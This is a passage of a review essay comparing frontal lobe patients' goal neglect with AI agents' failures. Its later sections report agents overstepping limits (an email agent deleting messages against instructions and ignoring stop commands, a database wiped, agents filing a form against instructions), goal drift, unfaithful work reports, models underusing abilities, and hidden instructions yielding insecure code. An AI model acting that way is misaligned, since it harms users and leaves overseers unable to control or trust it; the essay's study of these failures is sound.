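Frontal lobe patients lose fluid intelligence on average, but typically 10 to 13 points rather than 30. The loss also varies a lot between patients. In Cipolotti and colleagues' study, 43% of patients with right frontal damage scored more than 1.5 standard deviations below the healthy average, compared with 22% of those with left frontal damage.

Daniel Tranel's group found no link between frontal damage and low scores on the WAIS's visual reasoning subtest. But they compared frontal lobe patients with patients who had damage elsewhere, so both groups might have lost some fluid intelligence. Cipolotti and colleagues also tested healthy people. Their 81 patients with damage outside the frontal lobes solved an average of 8.1 problems, significantly more than the frontal lobe patients and not reliably fewer than the healthy people.

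### Comparing people with equal fluid intelligence

A loss of 11 points may or may not be the reason why a patient leaves tasks undone. To find out, researchers compare patients with healthy people of the same fluid intelligence. They rarely have enough people to pair off individually, so they make the comparison statistically, by adjusting for a covariate. They estimate how much a test score usually changes with each IQ point and subtract the part of the group difference that this predicts:

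adjusted difference = raw difference − (change in score per IQ point × difference in IQ)

On card sorting, for example, Roca and colleagues' patients made 12.9 errors and their healthy volunteers 8.0, a difference of 4.9. Errors correlated at −.61 with Culture Fair IQ, or about a third of an error fewer for each extra IQ point. The patients' IQs were 13 points lower on average, so IQ alone predicts about 4.3 of the extra errors and leaves about 0.6 unexplained. Roca and colleagues' own analysis gave a p value of .36 for the difference after adjusting for IQ. That means that if patients and healthy people with the same IQ were equally good at card sorting, a difference at least this large would still turn up in 36% of samples.

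A subgroup of 21 patients and 25 new volunteers then took 12 more tests. The patients did significantly worse on six. Adjustment removed the difference on one of these, a gambling game in which people have to learn which decks of cards lose money in the long run. The patients were still worse at explaining proverbs, ending a sentence with an unrelated word, holding back a response, and noticing when a character in a story had said something tactless. They also still did worse on the Hotel test, where their time on the five jobs deviated from an even split by an average of 585 seconds, compared with 319 for healthy people.

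Hotel scores correlated only .25 with Culture Fair IQ. If the groups again differed by about 13 IQ points, that would account for about 50 of the 266 seconds between them. Unreliability in the Hotel test probably doesn't explain the low correlation on its own, because noise would also blur the difference between patients and healthy people, which was more than one standard deviation. The Hotel test also doesn't seem to be just a more sensitive test of the same loss, because it would then correlate strongly with the Culture Fair. By contrast, goal neglect in the letter-monitoring task is closely related to fluid intelligence in most studies.

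A better objection is to how the test is scored. The same total deviation can come from leaving jobs out or from trying all five unevenly, so the averages don't show how many patients left a job out. *Bridging experimental neuroscience and clinical neuropsychology* (2024), a viewpoint article, argues more generally that traditional scores often miss the complexity of behaviour after frontal damage, and suggests developing better ones.

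Adjusting for Culture Fair scores can also remove too much. If card sorting and the Culture Fair both require people to drop one approach and try another, a patient who had lost only that ability would do badly on both, and the adjustment would erase a specific deficit. Roca and colleagues looked for signs of this. If the Culture Fair score is an average of several separate abilities, a patient who has lost one must be unusually good at the others to reach a given IQ, and so should do worse than that IQ predicts on some tests and better on others. The results showed little sign of patients doing better than predicted. Roca and colleagues accept that this doesn't rule the idea out, because with many abilities in the average, each of the others would need to be only slightly better than expected.

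The group has since used the same method with other conditions, including schizophrenia (Roca, Manes and colleagues, 2014, *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in schizophrenia*). According to Smith and colleagues, deficits on the Hotel task repeatedly remained after adjustment in this work, while deficits in card sorting and other classic tests largely disappeared.

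Studies disagree about the word-production test, however. Roca and colleagues' patients produced 34 words and healthy people 42, a difference that narrowly missed significance after adjustment (p = .07). Chan, MacPherson and colleagues (2018), in *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory*, compared 39 frontal lobe patients with 46 healthy people and found a much larger difference, 31 words against 50, which remained significant after adjustment (p < .001). Their patients were also slower on the Stroop test, in which people name the ink colour of words that spell a different colour, such as "red" in blue ink. The patients took 154 seconds and healthy people 125, and this difference also remained significant after adjustment (p = .02), although only 23 patients took the test.

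Chan and colleagues measured fluid intelligence with only 12 Raven's problems. Such a short test is imprecise, so adjusting for its scores removes too little of the effect of intelligence. That could explain part of the deficit that remained after the adjustment, but not easily a difference between the two sides of the brain. Patients with left frontal damage produced 27 words and those with right frontal damage 38, although their Raven's scores were about the same. Roca and colleagues suggest that they may have missed such an effect because few of their patients had much damage towards the back of the left frontal lobe. Cipolotti and colleagues also concluded, in their 2020 study of rule breaking, that word production can't be reduced to fluid intelligence. Duncan's explanation therefore works well for card sorting, less well for word production, and poorly for the Hotel test.

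### Locating the remaining deficit

If the patients have lost a separate control function, the deficits that remain after adjusting for IQ may be linked to damage in a particular area. Roca and colleagues averaged how far each patient's scores on the five tests fell below those predicted from IQ. In the six patients with the worst averages, the damage overlapped near the front of the frontal lobes, especially on the right.

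They then divided the frontal lobes into four parts and measured the damage to each part in every patient. Patients with larger lesions in the right front part tended to score further below what their IQ predicted, with a correlation of −.59. The correlation was still −.52 after they allowed for total lesion size. Damage to the other three parts had no significant relationship with the scores.

This is suggestive, but the evidence for the location comes from about 20 patients, and the six whose results suggested the location were among those used to test it. The five deficits were also only weakly related. Among the patients, the typical correlation between the residuals from two tests was .14.

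The group followed this up in *The role of Area 10 (BA10) in human multitasking* (2011). Patients whose damage included area 10, the region at the very front of the brain, did worse than healthy people on tests of multitasking and of inferring what others think or feel. Patients with frontal damage elsewhere did not, although they did worse than healthy people on a short set of executive tests, mainly at holding back responses and at abstract reasoning. A general decline in executive function is therefore unlikely to explain the multitasking problem. Multitasking scores were also related to the amount of damage on the outer side of area 10 in the right hemisphere.

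This fits with Volle and colleagues' finding that patients with damage at the tip of the right frontal lobe were late to act when their only cue was the passage of time. Together, the two studies are the best anatomical evidence for a separate control function that people need when they switch tasks without a prompt.

### The multiple-demand network

Duncan's explanation makes a different anatomical prediction. If the regions he calls the multiple-demand network support fluid intelligence, damage to them should lower it more than equally large lesions elsewhere. In brain scans, these regions all become more active during many kinds of demanding task, including tests of working memory, attention switching and holding back responses. *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control* describes the network as including parts of the outer and upper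 inner surfaces of the frontal lobes, the front of the insula, and a groove in the parietal lobe, towards the back of the brain.

Smith and colleagues found roughly this in 32 patients with damage in various parts of the brain. The volume of damage inside the network correlated at −.53 with Culture Fair IQ, while damage to a different network, which is usually more active at rest, had no such relationship. Nine of these patients had also been in an earlier study by the same group that reported the same effect in 80 patients. Without those nine, the correlation was −.39.

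Cipolotti and colleagues found no such effect with a larger sample. Among the 176 patients with brain scans, those with damage to the network did no worse on Raven's problems than those without, and the extent of the damage made no difference. Damage to the right frontal lobe did affect performance. They also point out that in the earlier study of 80 patients, the relationship was not significant among the 44 with purely frontal damage once the researchers allowed for damage outside the network.

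The studies measured damage differently, which may explain part of the conflict. Smith and colleagues used the volume of damaged tissue inside the network, while Cipolotti and colleagues used the percentage of the lesion that lay inside it. By the second measure, a patient with a 2-millilitre lesion wholly inside the network scores 100%, and one with a 40-millilitre lesion half inside it scores 50%, despite having lost ten times as much of the network. The simpler comparison, between patients with and without damage to the network, included only 23 patients without it. Cipolotti and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't exclude Duncan's proposal.

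Both groups agree that frontal damage can lower fluid intelligence, but they disagree about which regions matter for it. Neither group's answer would explain the deficits on the Hotel task, because in Smith and colleagues' patients these deficits had no significant relationship with damage to the multiple-demand network.

### Low scores with unrelated causes

Smith and colleagues wanted to know what explains the Hotel deficits. They gave 32 patients and 30 healthy people their shorter, three-job version of the Hotel test and two new tests. In Situations, people read 12 short stories about everyday life and chose the best of three answers to questions about what to do or what a character felt. In Switch Time, they judged either a picture or a word, depending on which corners of a small square were rounded. The cue changed after 4, 6 or 12 trials of the same kind. If patients become too absorbed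 in one job to think of the next, they should have more trouble switching after a long run than after a short one.

| Measure | Patients | Healthy people | p before adjustment | p after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel: deviation from an even split | 335 s | 158 s | .002 | .013 |
| Situations: wrong answers | 17% | 12% | .008 | .039 |
| Situations: time per correct answer | 10.5 s | 6.95 s | .002 | .016 |
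| Switch Time: extra delay after 12 trials compared with 4 | 0.66 s | 0.00 s | < .001 | .001 |

All four differences remained after adjustment for Culture Fair IQ, which was 96 in the patients and 107 in the healthy group. The Hotel result agrees with the one from 2010, but these patients had damage in many parts of the brain. When Smith and colleagues looked only at the 14 patients with purely frontal damage, the results were similar, except that the difference in wrong answers on Situations disappeared after adjustment.

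The resting network did not explain these deficits. The researchers had expected that it might, partly because it includes a large area near the front of the frontal lobes. The six patients who did worst relative to their IQ had damage scattered across the brain. Even among the patients with purely frontal damage, the four who did worst were not damaged in the same place, so this study does not support the earlier finding about the right front part, though fourteen patients are too few to refute it.

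The deficits were also at most weakly correlated. Among patients, Hotel scores correlated .31 and .23 with the two Situations measures and −.01 with the extra delay in Switch Time. The last figure counts against the idea that patients fail the Hotel test because they get stuck in one job. They did have trouble switching after a long run, but the patients with the most trouble were not the ones who divided their time worst in the Hotel test. One possible reason is that Switch Time has a faint cue for when to switch, whereas the Hotel test has none.

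Smith and colleagues conclude that open-ended tests don't measure any single control function. On this view, one patient may run over time because she works slowly and another because he forgets to check the clock. The tests detect brain damage well because people can fail them in many ways.

The low correlations are weaker evidence against a single shared cause than they look. People do the Hotel test differently the second time, as Smith and colleagues saw, so a single score is probably not very reliable. If Hotel and Situations each had a reliability of about .45, like the Modified Six Elements Test, they would be expected to correlate at no more than about .45 even if they measured the same thing. An observed correlation of .31 would then be fairly high. With 32 patients, the true correlation could be from about −.04 to .59. The study makes a single shared cause less likely but cannot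 rule one out.

Manly's experiment with tones, described earlier, is also hard to reconcile with a long list of unrelated causes, since one simple reminder to think about the goal helped the patients as a group. Smith and colleagues interrupted their version of the test after every seven items, and the patients still did much worse than healthy people. But during these interruptions, people had to handle a sheet of paper or point at something in the room. Nobody had told the patients to use the interruptions as a prompt to think about the whole task, as Manly's group had done with the tones.

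### What a dissociation proves

The argument for a separate control function relies heavily on dissociations, but a single dissociation may only mean that one test is harder than the other. Suppose card sorting and the Hotel test both depend on the same ability, and card sorting requires 60 units of it while the Hotel test requires 90. A patient who drops from 100 units to 80 will pass card sorting and fail the Hotel test, so he will seem to have lost something that only the Hotel test requires.

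A double dissociation rules this explanation out. If scores on both tests depend on a single ability, and more of it always means a better score, then Anna must have more of it than Ben if she beats him at card sorting. She therefore can't score worse than Ben on the Hotel test. If she does score worse, the two tests must depend on at least two things. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* gives a formal proof of this.

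But the proof does not show what the two things are, and the tests may share most of their ingredients. To infer separate brain systems, researchers have traditionally assumed that the mind consists of fairly self-contained modules, and *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* notes that this assumption has been extensively criticized. Researchers also have to know which direction counts as better on each test, because, as *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* explains, reversing one of the scales turns a double dissociation into an ordinary association. Time allocation in the Hotel test is somewhat open to this problem, since an uneven split can be a deliberate and reasonable choice.

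Unreliable scores can produce what looks like a double dissociation. If two tests measure exactly the same ability, but one has a reliability of .90 and the other .45, random error alone would give about 24% of people scores that differ by 15 points or more on an IQ scale. Half of these people would appear to be impaired on the first test and half on the second. A researcher who searched a clinic's files for striking cases of each kind would find many.

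This is a reason for caution about the two patients in Shallice and Burgess's 1991 study who failed the new tests but passed the standard frontal ones. Their failures were severe and matched their difficulties in daily life, so random error is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Group studies are less vulnerable, provided the groups are comparable. *Methodological issues and controversies in research on cognitive disorders* (Damasceno, 2010) lists group differences that can produce a misleading result, including age, education, the size and cause of the damage, and the examiner's experience. If the groups are small, researchers may also describe an ability as spared when they had too few patients to detect a deficit.

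Cipolotti and colleagues' 2022 study found a double dissociation that avoids most of these problems. Patients with right frontal damage solved fewer of Raven's problems than those with left frontal damage (6.5 compared with 7.7), while patients with left frontal damage did worse at producing words. The groups were large, and the researchers had excluded people with obvious language impairments. So word production and fluid intelligence can't depend on a single ability. But producing words for a minute is very different from keeping track of several errands, and there is less evidence that keeping track of errands is separate from fluid intelligence.

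### The reverse pattern in multiple sclerosis

Frontal lobe patients do worse on the Hotel test than their fluid intelligence predicts. People with multiple sclerosis may show the reverse pattern, with reduced fluid intelligence and a normal Hotel score. The disease damages the insulation around nerve fibres throughout the brain. In *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in multiple sclerosis*, Goitia, Bruno and colleagues (2020) tested 36 people with the relapsing form and mild disability, and 42 healthy people of similar age and education.

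The patients scored 9.2 on the WAIS's visual reasoning subtest and the healthy people 12.0, a difference of about one standard deviation. The patients also did worse on card sorting, word production and the Trail Making Test, but none of these differences remained significant after adjustment for visual reasoning. On the Hotel test, the patients deviated from an even split of their time by 466 seconds and the healthy people by 400, but this difference was not significant (p = .148).

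Frontal lobe patients have a Hotel deficit that fluid intelligence doesn't explain. A double dissociation would also require people with lower fluid intelligence and no Hotel deficit, and it isn't clear that the people with multiple sclerosis fit that description. Their fluid intelligence is lower, but the difference on the Hotel test was in the direction of a deficit. Goitia and colleagues had expected a deficit and suggest that their sample was too small. Only 31 of the patients had Hotel scores, and the published figures are compatible with anything from a deficit of about 155 seconds to an advantage of about 23 seconds. If the real deficit is as large as the observed one, a study of this size would have had only about a 30% chance of detecting it.

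The healthy volunteers also did worse than those in the 2010 study, who deviated by 319 seconds, which makes a deficit in the patients harder to detect. Still, the result shows that a large drop in visual reasoning can occur with at most a modest change in how people divide their time, as we would expect if fluid intelligence contributes only a little to the Hotel score. Researchers would need about 130 people in each group to rule out a Hotel deficit of even this modest size in people with multiple sclerosis.

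## AI agents that state a requirement and do not meet it

An AI agent, like Luria's patients, can repeat an instruction that it is breaking. That alone doesn't make the two failures alike. Duncan's group called an error goal neglect only after ruling out misunderstanding, forgetting and inability, and we can hold agents to the same standard. An agent shows goal neglect if four things are true:

1. The requirement was still available to it when it acted.
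2. It can state the requirement.
3. It can meet the requirement when someone prompts it.
4. It did not meet the requirement without a prompt.

The first condition needs particular care with agents. At each step, a language model works from its context, the text it receives, which includes its instructions and a record of what it has done so far. The context has a maximum length, so when the record gets too long, many agent programs replace the older parts with a summary (compaction). If the summary leaves out a rule, the agent loses that rule, like a shopper whose list someone has swapped for a shorter one.

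The third condition rules out inability, but no condition in the list rules out a deliberate choice, since an agent that decides to break a rule could also state it and follow it on request. So researchers also have to check what the agent wrote before it acted and whether another of its instructions conflicted with the rule. A model's stated reasons are imperfect evidence because they don't always match what determines its behaviour.

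Agents are in some ways easier to test than people, because researchers can save the exact text a model received. They can also copy a run just before an error and continue it twice, once with a question about the rule and once without. But the question can give away the answer. In the letter-monitoring task, Duncan's group asked people what they should do when they saw a plus, without revealing the answer. A user who asks an agent "Didn't I tell you to wait?" has supplied the rule, and the agent can agree without having kept any record of it.

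### The email agent

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her email. Willison (2026) reproduced her account on his blog. She asked the agent to suggest which messages to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but on her real inbox the agent started deleting messages. She sent it commands including "Do not do that" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but it carried on until she ran to her computer and stopped it. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), she later asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction not to act without approval. It replied, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it".

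Yue's explanation was that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that the agent lost her original instruction as a result. If she is right, the case fails the first condition, because the agent no longer had the instruction and so could not neglect it. Its later reply sounds like Baddeley's man with the scissors, who said he knew he wasn't to cut the string and went on cutting, but it is weak evidence that the agent still had the instruction, because Yue's question contained the rule.

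Yue's explanation may be wrong. The website CoClaw points out that nobody has independently confirmed that compaction caused the loss. Yue also says in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* that she had deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, but might have missed something. If one was left, the agent may have followed it instead of her instruction.

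Compaction is a poor explanation for the ignored stop messages, since Yue sent them while the agent was deleting her email. But the model may not have received them in time, because an agent program can hold new messages until the current job is finished. The published screenshot shows only when she sent them. Settling the question would require the text the model received just before the first deletion and after each stop message.

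Other reported incidents also leave the cause unclear. *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 that its agents had submitted a federal form against instructions. The agents may have neglected the instruction, lost it from their context or decided to override it. Distinguishing these requires knowing what was in the context and what the agents wrote before they acted. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) describes a coding agent that destroyed a company's database in nine seconds. The apology is even weaker evidence than a repeated rule, because a model can apologise for any bad outcome, including one that no instruction prohibited.

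SmarterArticles reports that in an October 2026 study by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon, agents exceeded the authority their users had granted in 19.2% of thousands of test runs. That figure covers overstepping for any reason, so it doesn't show how often an agent had a rule in its context and lost track of it.

### Measuring whether a model uses its abilities

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea et al., 2025) introduces a way to tell whether a model lacks an ability or has it but fails to use it. The paper defines goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its resources and abilities to achieve a given goal.

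Their tasks take place in a simulated world of blocks, which the model controls by typing commands. In the simplest task, it has to build the tallest possible tower from two of three, four or five blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high. The model can measure each one as often as it likes, but a reading is typically off by about 10%. Averaging helps, and nine readings of a block cut the typical error to a third. The method has four steps:

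1. Test the ability alone. The model's only job is to estimate the height of one block, and the researchers record its errors.
2. Predict the result if the model fully used that ability. A computer takes the true heights of a set of blocks, adds errors drawn from step 1, and picks the two blocks that then look tallest. It does this 10,000 times.
3. Work out the result of choosing two blocks at random.
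4. Give the model the whole task and see where its result falls between the other two.

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (predicted result − random result)

Two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average. Suppose a model measures well enough, when measuring is its only task, that its towers should average 16.8 cm, but they average only 16.2 cm. Its goal-directedness is its actual gain over random divided by its expected gain, which is 1.2 ÷ 1.8, or 0.67. A model that is bad at measuring can still score 1 if its towers are as good as its measurements allow.

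Everitt and colleagues used the same method for three harder tasks.

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Build the tallest two-block tower | Measuring |
| Cognitive Effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers, with the lower one as tall as possible | Listing the possible divisions, working out their heights, picking the best |
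| Plan and Execute | Do the same and build the towers, despite random distractions and actions that go wrong | The same, plus building a requested arrangement |
| Combined | Do the same without knowing the heights | All of these |

The study tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks. Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness, which is a score of 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and on the two tasks that required measuring, their shortfall was small enough that it could be due to chance. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building an arrangement on request, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan the arrangement.

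Much of the shortfall came from the models measuring too little. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then continued without taking them, which made its towers worse.

This comes close to passing the four-part test. The tasks were short, and the models' written reasoning nearly always contained the right general plan. Everitt and colleagues also ran a control experiment that bears on the third condition. They asked the Gemini models for one step at a time, first the height of each block in turn and then the height of the tower. The models generally did better than in the ordinary task, although the context was at least as long. So a long context was not the main problem, and the models could do each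 step when asked for it.

General encouragement helped less. When the researchers told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", its towers improved but still fell well short of the prediction. Manly's patients did better after tones that only reminded them to think about their goal, so the model seems to have needed more specific help than they did.

It is unclear whether a model that measures too little has neglected a requirement. The instructions allowed repeated measurements but did not require them. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it would proceed "for now", which sounds more like settling for less than forgetting a goal. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained models to finish promptly and keep their output short, so a model could be giving up accuracy for speed. A low score shows that a model did not use an ability it has, but does not show the reason.

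The method also assumes that models try their hardest on the separate steps. If they hold back there too, the prediction is too low and the score is too high. All eight models date from 2024 or early 2025. The researchers also tried models that reason at length before acting, but left them out because these models often made up the simulation's replies instead of waiting for them.

### Reasoning correctly and choosing something else

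Researchers use the term "knowing-doing gap" for more than one kind of failure in which a model works out what to do and then does something else. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to models that write down a correct algorithm but make mistakes in carrying it out, and notes that a separate program can run the algorithm instead. This failure is due to inability rather than neglect, as when someone can explain long division but gets the sums wrong.

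A better candidate comes from Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*. They gave Google's Gemma 2 model a row of buttons that paid out different average rewards, and 50 presses to collect as much as it could. A player in this position has to try enough buttons to find a good one without wasting too many presses on bad ones. One standard solution gives each button a score and always presses the button with the highest:

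score = average reward so far + a bonus that is larger the less often the player has pressed the button

The researchers asked the largest version of the model, with 27 billion parameters, to write out this method, calculate the scores and act on them. It identified the right button 87% of the time. Even when it did, it usually pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. The paper gives the share of these "greedy" choices as 58% in one place and 64% in another. The model pressed the button it had itself identified as right only 21% of the time.

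The model had the requirement available, since it had written out the answer moments earlier. But there is no evidence that it would have pressed the right button if someone had pointed out the mismatch. The problem seems fairly specific. When the model had to try every button once at the start, it did almost as well as the standard solution, so it may have had a habit of avoiding untried buttons that was strong enough to override its calculation. Training can weaken this habit. An extra reward for pressing untried buttons raised the share of buttons that a smaller Gemma model tried from about 50% to 70%.

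Gemma 2 is a small model by current standards. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) tested four newer models for a similar gap. Each model ordered stock for an imaginary electronics importer over 26 weeks. Six things could go wrong, such as a supplier failing or a port becoming congested, and the model received only unreliable signs of them. Every week it had to write down its diagnosis of the situation before placing an order, so the researchers could compare the two.

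The cost score uses a scale much like the one for goal-directedness. A simple ordering rule that uses none of the warning signs scores 0. A program that has the same signs as the model, and calculates the probability of each hidden problem exactly, scores 1. In one run, the simple rule cost $9,101, the program $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. Claude saved $562 of a possible $2,169, for a score of 0.26. The table gives the results for all 50 scenarios.

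| Model | Hidden problems noticed | Average score | Correctly diagnosed weeks that ended in a shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 34% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 26% |

The models were about equally good at detecting problems, and usually did so within a week. But two of them did worse on average than a rule that does not detect problems at all, so detecting problems was not enough to produce good decisions.

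Deb and Krishnan warn against treating the shortages as evidence of knowing without doing, even though the shortages look like the most direct evidence of it. All four models ran out of stock more often in weeks when they had diagnosed a problem than in weeks when they had missed one. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 34% and 19%. Severe problems are easier to notice and also more likely to cause a shortage. A shortage can also result from an order the model placed weeks earlier.

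The written explanations suggest poor planning more than neglect. Two models acted on problems they had noticed, but chose badly. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly reported that the port was congested, but then counted 104 units stuck behind the congestion as incoming stock and ordered nothing, although its shelves had been empty for two weeks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reacted to a two-week canal closure by buying so much protection that it was still paying for it after the canal reopened.

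GPT-5.4 came closer to leaving something out. Freight prices spiked in many scenarios, and in 87% of these the model mentioned the spikes but never locked in a price. But doing so was optional, and the model may have thought it a bad deal. The scale can't settle this because its upper end is the performance of a nearly ideal program, not what the model had shown it could do. A model may score low because it can't plan that well. Everitt and colleagues avoid this problem by testing each model's abilities first.

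### Goal drift over long runs

The block tasks take a few dozen steps at most, and agents now work for much longer. Goal drift is a tendency to depart from an assigned goal as a run goes on. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied it in a stock-trading simulation where each step is a quarter of a year. The agent's permanent instructions, called the system prompt, gave it one of two incompatible goals, either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in.

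In one experiment, the agent received emails and news articles that favoured a competing goal but did not order it to switch. Drift from the assigned goal was scored from 0 (none) to 1 (maximum). When the system prompt only told the agent to maximise profit, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93. Explicitly ordering the agent to ignore emissions reduced drift significantly in every model. Some of the drift may therefore have come from the models treating the goal as open to interpretation rather than neglecting it.

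Another experiment required the agent to change course by itself, as the Hotel test does. The agent first pursued profit until the fund reached a certain size, and then had to switch to reducing emissions. The system prompt included an instruction to also sell its high-emission shares at that point. Arike and colleagues scored two kinds of failure separately. Drift through action meant buying the wrong shares or leaving money idle, and drift through inaction meant keeping shares the agent should have sold.

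Drift through inaction was consistently greater than drift through action. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, bought almost only the right shares after the switch, but it kept more of the old ones the longer the first phase had lasted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift through action in 240 runs, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a first phase of only 16 quarters.

Many of these failures don't meet the second condition. At the end of the runs that combined a switch with pressure from emails and articles, the researchers asked each agent what its goal was. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never gave a wrong goal. The models that drifted more misstated their goal more often, and GPT-4o mini did so in a large majority of runs. In the letter-monitoring task, by contrast, even the people who had ignored the sign throughout the first block could state the rule correctly.

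Arike and colleagues then tested whether agents drift because the instructions are too far back in the context. They replaced the first phase with a single meaningless message of the same length, and drift fell sharply in most cases. When they instead replaced the agent's own earlier responses with nonsense, drift increased with the number of nonsense responses. They concluded that agents tend to continue whatever pattern they find in the context, although most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant. This tendency resembles Norman and Shallice's account of routine behaviour, in which a familiar action continues unless something interrupts it, more than Duncan's account, in which a person neglects a requirement because they have too much to take in at the start.

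Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading experiments with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3. Under pressure from emails and articles, the newer models showed almost no drift over 30 quarters. The researchers then had them take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, with the record of its actions in their context. Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift. The versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before acting usually identified the right goal but had trouble pursuing it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to pursuing the right goal.

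The closest match to goal neglect came when models took over after a 32-quarter first phase and a missed switch, this time from low-emission investments to profit. Only GPT-5.1 consistently corrected the whole portfolio within ten quarters. Most of the others recognised the new goal and put each quarter's new money into profitable companies, but didn't sell the shares they already held. If a fund has $80 million in the wrong shares and the agent puts $20 million of new money into the right ones, the agent's drift score is 0.8, even though it made every purchase correctly.

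The system prompt explicitly required the agent to use its total budget, including the shares it already held. The models had also fully corrected their portfolios in other experiments, so they could probably have done so here. The second condition remains partly open, because an agent may be able to say that its goal is profit but not that this means selling the old shares. A researcher could copy one of these runs, ask the agent what the instructions require for the existing shares, and let the run continue. If the agent answered correctly and then sold them, it would pass all four parts of the test.

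Menon and colleagues also gave agents conflicting instructions. The system prompt told them to pursue profit, and a user message then told them to reduce emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini followed the system prompt in every run, while the Gemini models usually followed the user. The Gemini models had switched goals without difficulty when the system prompt itself changed, so Menon and colleagues think they were choosing to give the user priority. Someone who saw only the trades might have mistaken this for neglect of the system prompt.

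Success on this test was a poor predictor of drift. Qwen3 followed the system prompt more often than any other model except the two from OpenAI, but it was among the most likely to continue another agent's drift. The reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted inherited drift in some experiments, although it usually followed the user when the user and the system prompt conflicted. This looks like a double dissociation between obeying the right instruction and continuing to obey it, but the trading experiments need repeating because each had only ten runs per model.

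How well agents recover also depends on the task. Menon and colleagues ran similar experiments in a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to keep insured patients ahead of uninsured ones in a queue. When models took over from GPT-4o mini after a missed switch, only Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to recover fully. Menon and colleagues suspect that this task was easier because it mostly involved sorting a list, whereas the trading agents had more tools and possible actions. The emergency room agent also sees everyone it still has to put in order, while a trading agent can invest each quarter's new money without looking at its old shares.

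## AI agents that do not check their own work

A developer asked a coding agent to fix a program that kept reporting missing database tables. The agent added some code and wrote that the tables would now exist by the time the program needed them. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent looked at its code again only after the developer complained, and found that the code discarded every instruction for creating a table because each one began with a comment. This case appears in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), which took it from a collection of real conversations between developers and agents.

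The agent could find and explain the mistake, but it already knew from the complaint that there was one. Without a complaint, an agent has to notice an error, correct it, and judge whether the work is finished. Brain damage can impair some of these abilities and spare others, so it makes sense to test them separately in agents too.

### The same error as one's own and as someone else's

Researchers first studied self-correction by asking a model to review its answer and improve it. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey of this work, concluded that self-correction helps when the model has reliable external feedback. Without such feedback, the results were often poor, and *Cross-Context Review* (2026) describes evidence that models sometimes changed right answers to wrong ones.

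A model that leaves an error in place may not know any better, or it may know and fail to look. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these by putting the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. One of the errors was that 1 + 1 is 3. A model that corrects the user but not itself must have had the knowledge. Tsui measures the gap like this:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own ÷ accuracy when it is the user's)

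Accuracy here is the share of trials in which the model reaches the right answer despite an error. On very easy questions, one small model's accuracy was 90.6% when the error was the user's and 46.2% when the error was its own, which gives a blind spot of 0.49.

The blind spot averaged 64.5% in 14 models that do not reason at length before answering. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%. Like the tones that helped Manly's patients in the Hotel test, the word doesn't identify the mistake, but unlike the tones, it hints that there is one.

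Tsui traces the problem to training examples, which are mostly polished answers without corrections. Training one small model on 5,306 examples that included corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%. Models trained to reason at length had little or no blind spot.

Tsui had inserted these errors. When models saw errors they had actually made, presented as the user's, they caught only 4.3 to 10.8%. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest, so the 64.5% figure is weak evidence of how often models in ordinary use overlook errors they could have fixed.

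In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write a patch, meaning a change to a program, and then rate it, either in the same conversation or in a new one where the patch appeared in the user's message. In the new conversation, a working patch had a 99% chance of getting a higher rating than a broken one. This fell to 92% when a follow-up question asked for the rating, and to 89% when the model wrote and rated the patch in a single reply. In another test, hidden instructions led the model to write insecure code. The model was up to five times as likely to approve this code when it appeared as the model's own earlier work as when it appeared in a user's message. The effect came from where the code appeared in the conversation, and telling a model that it had written the code made little difference.

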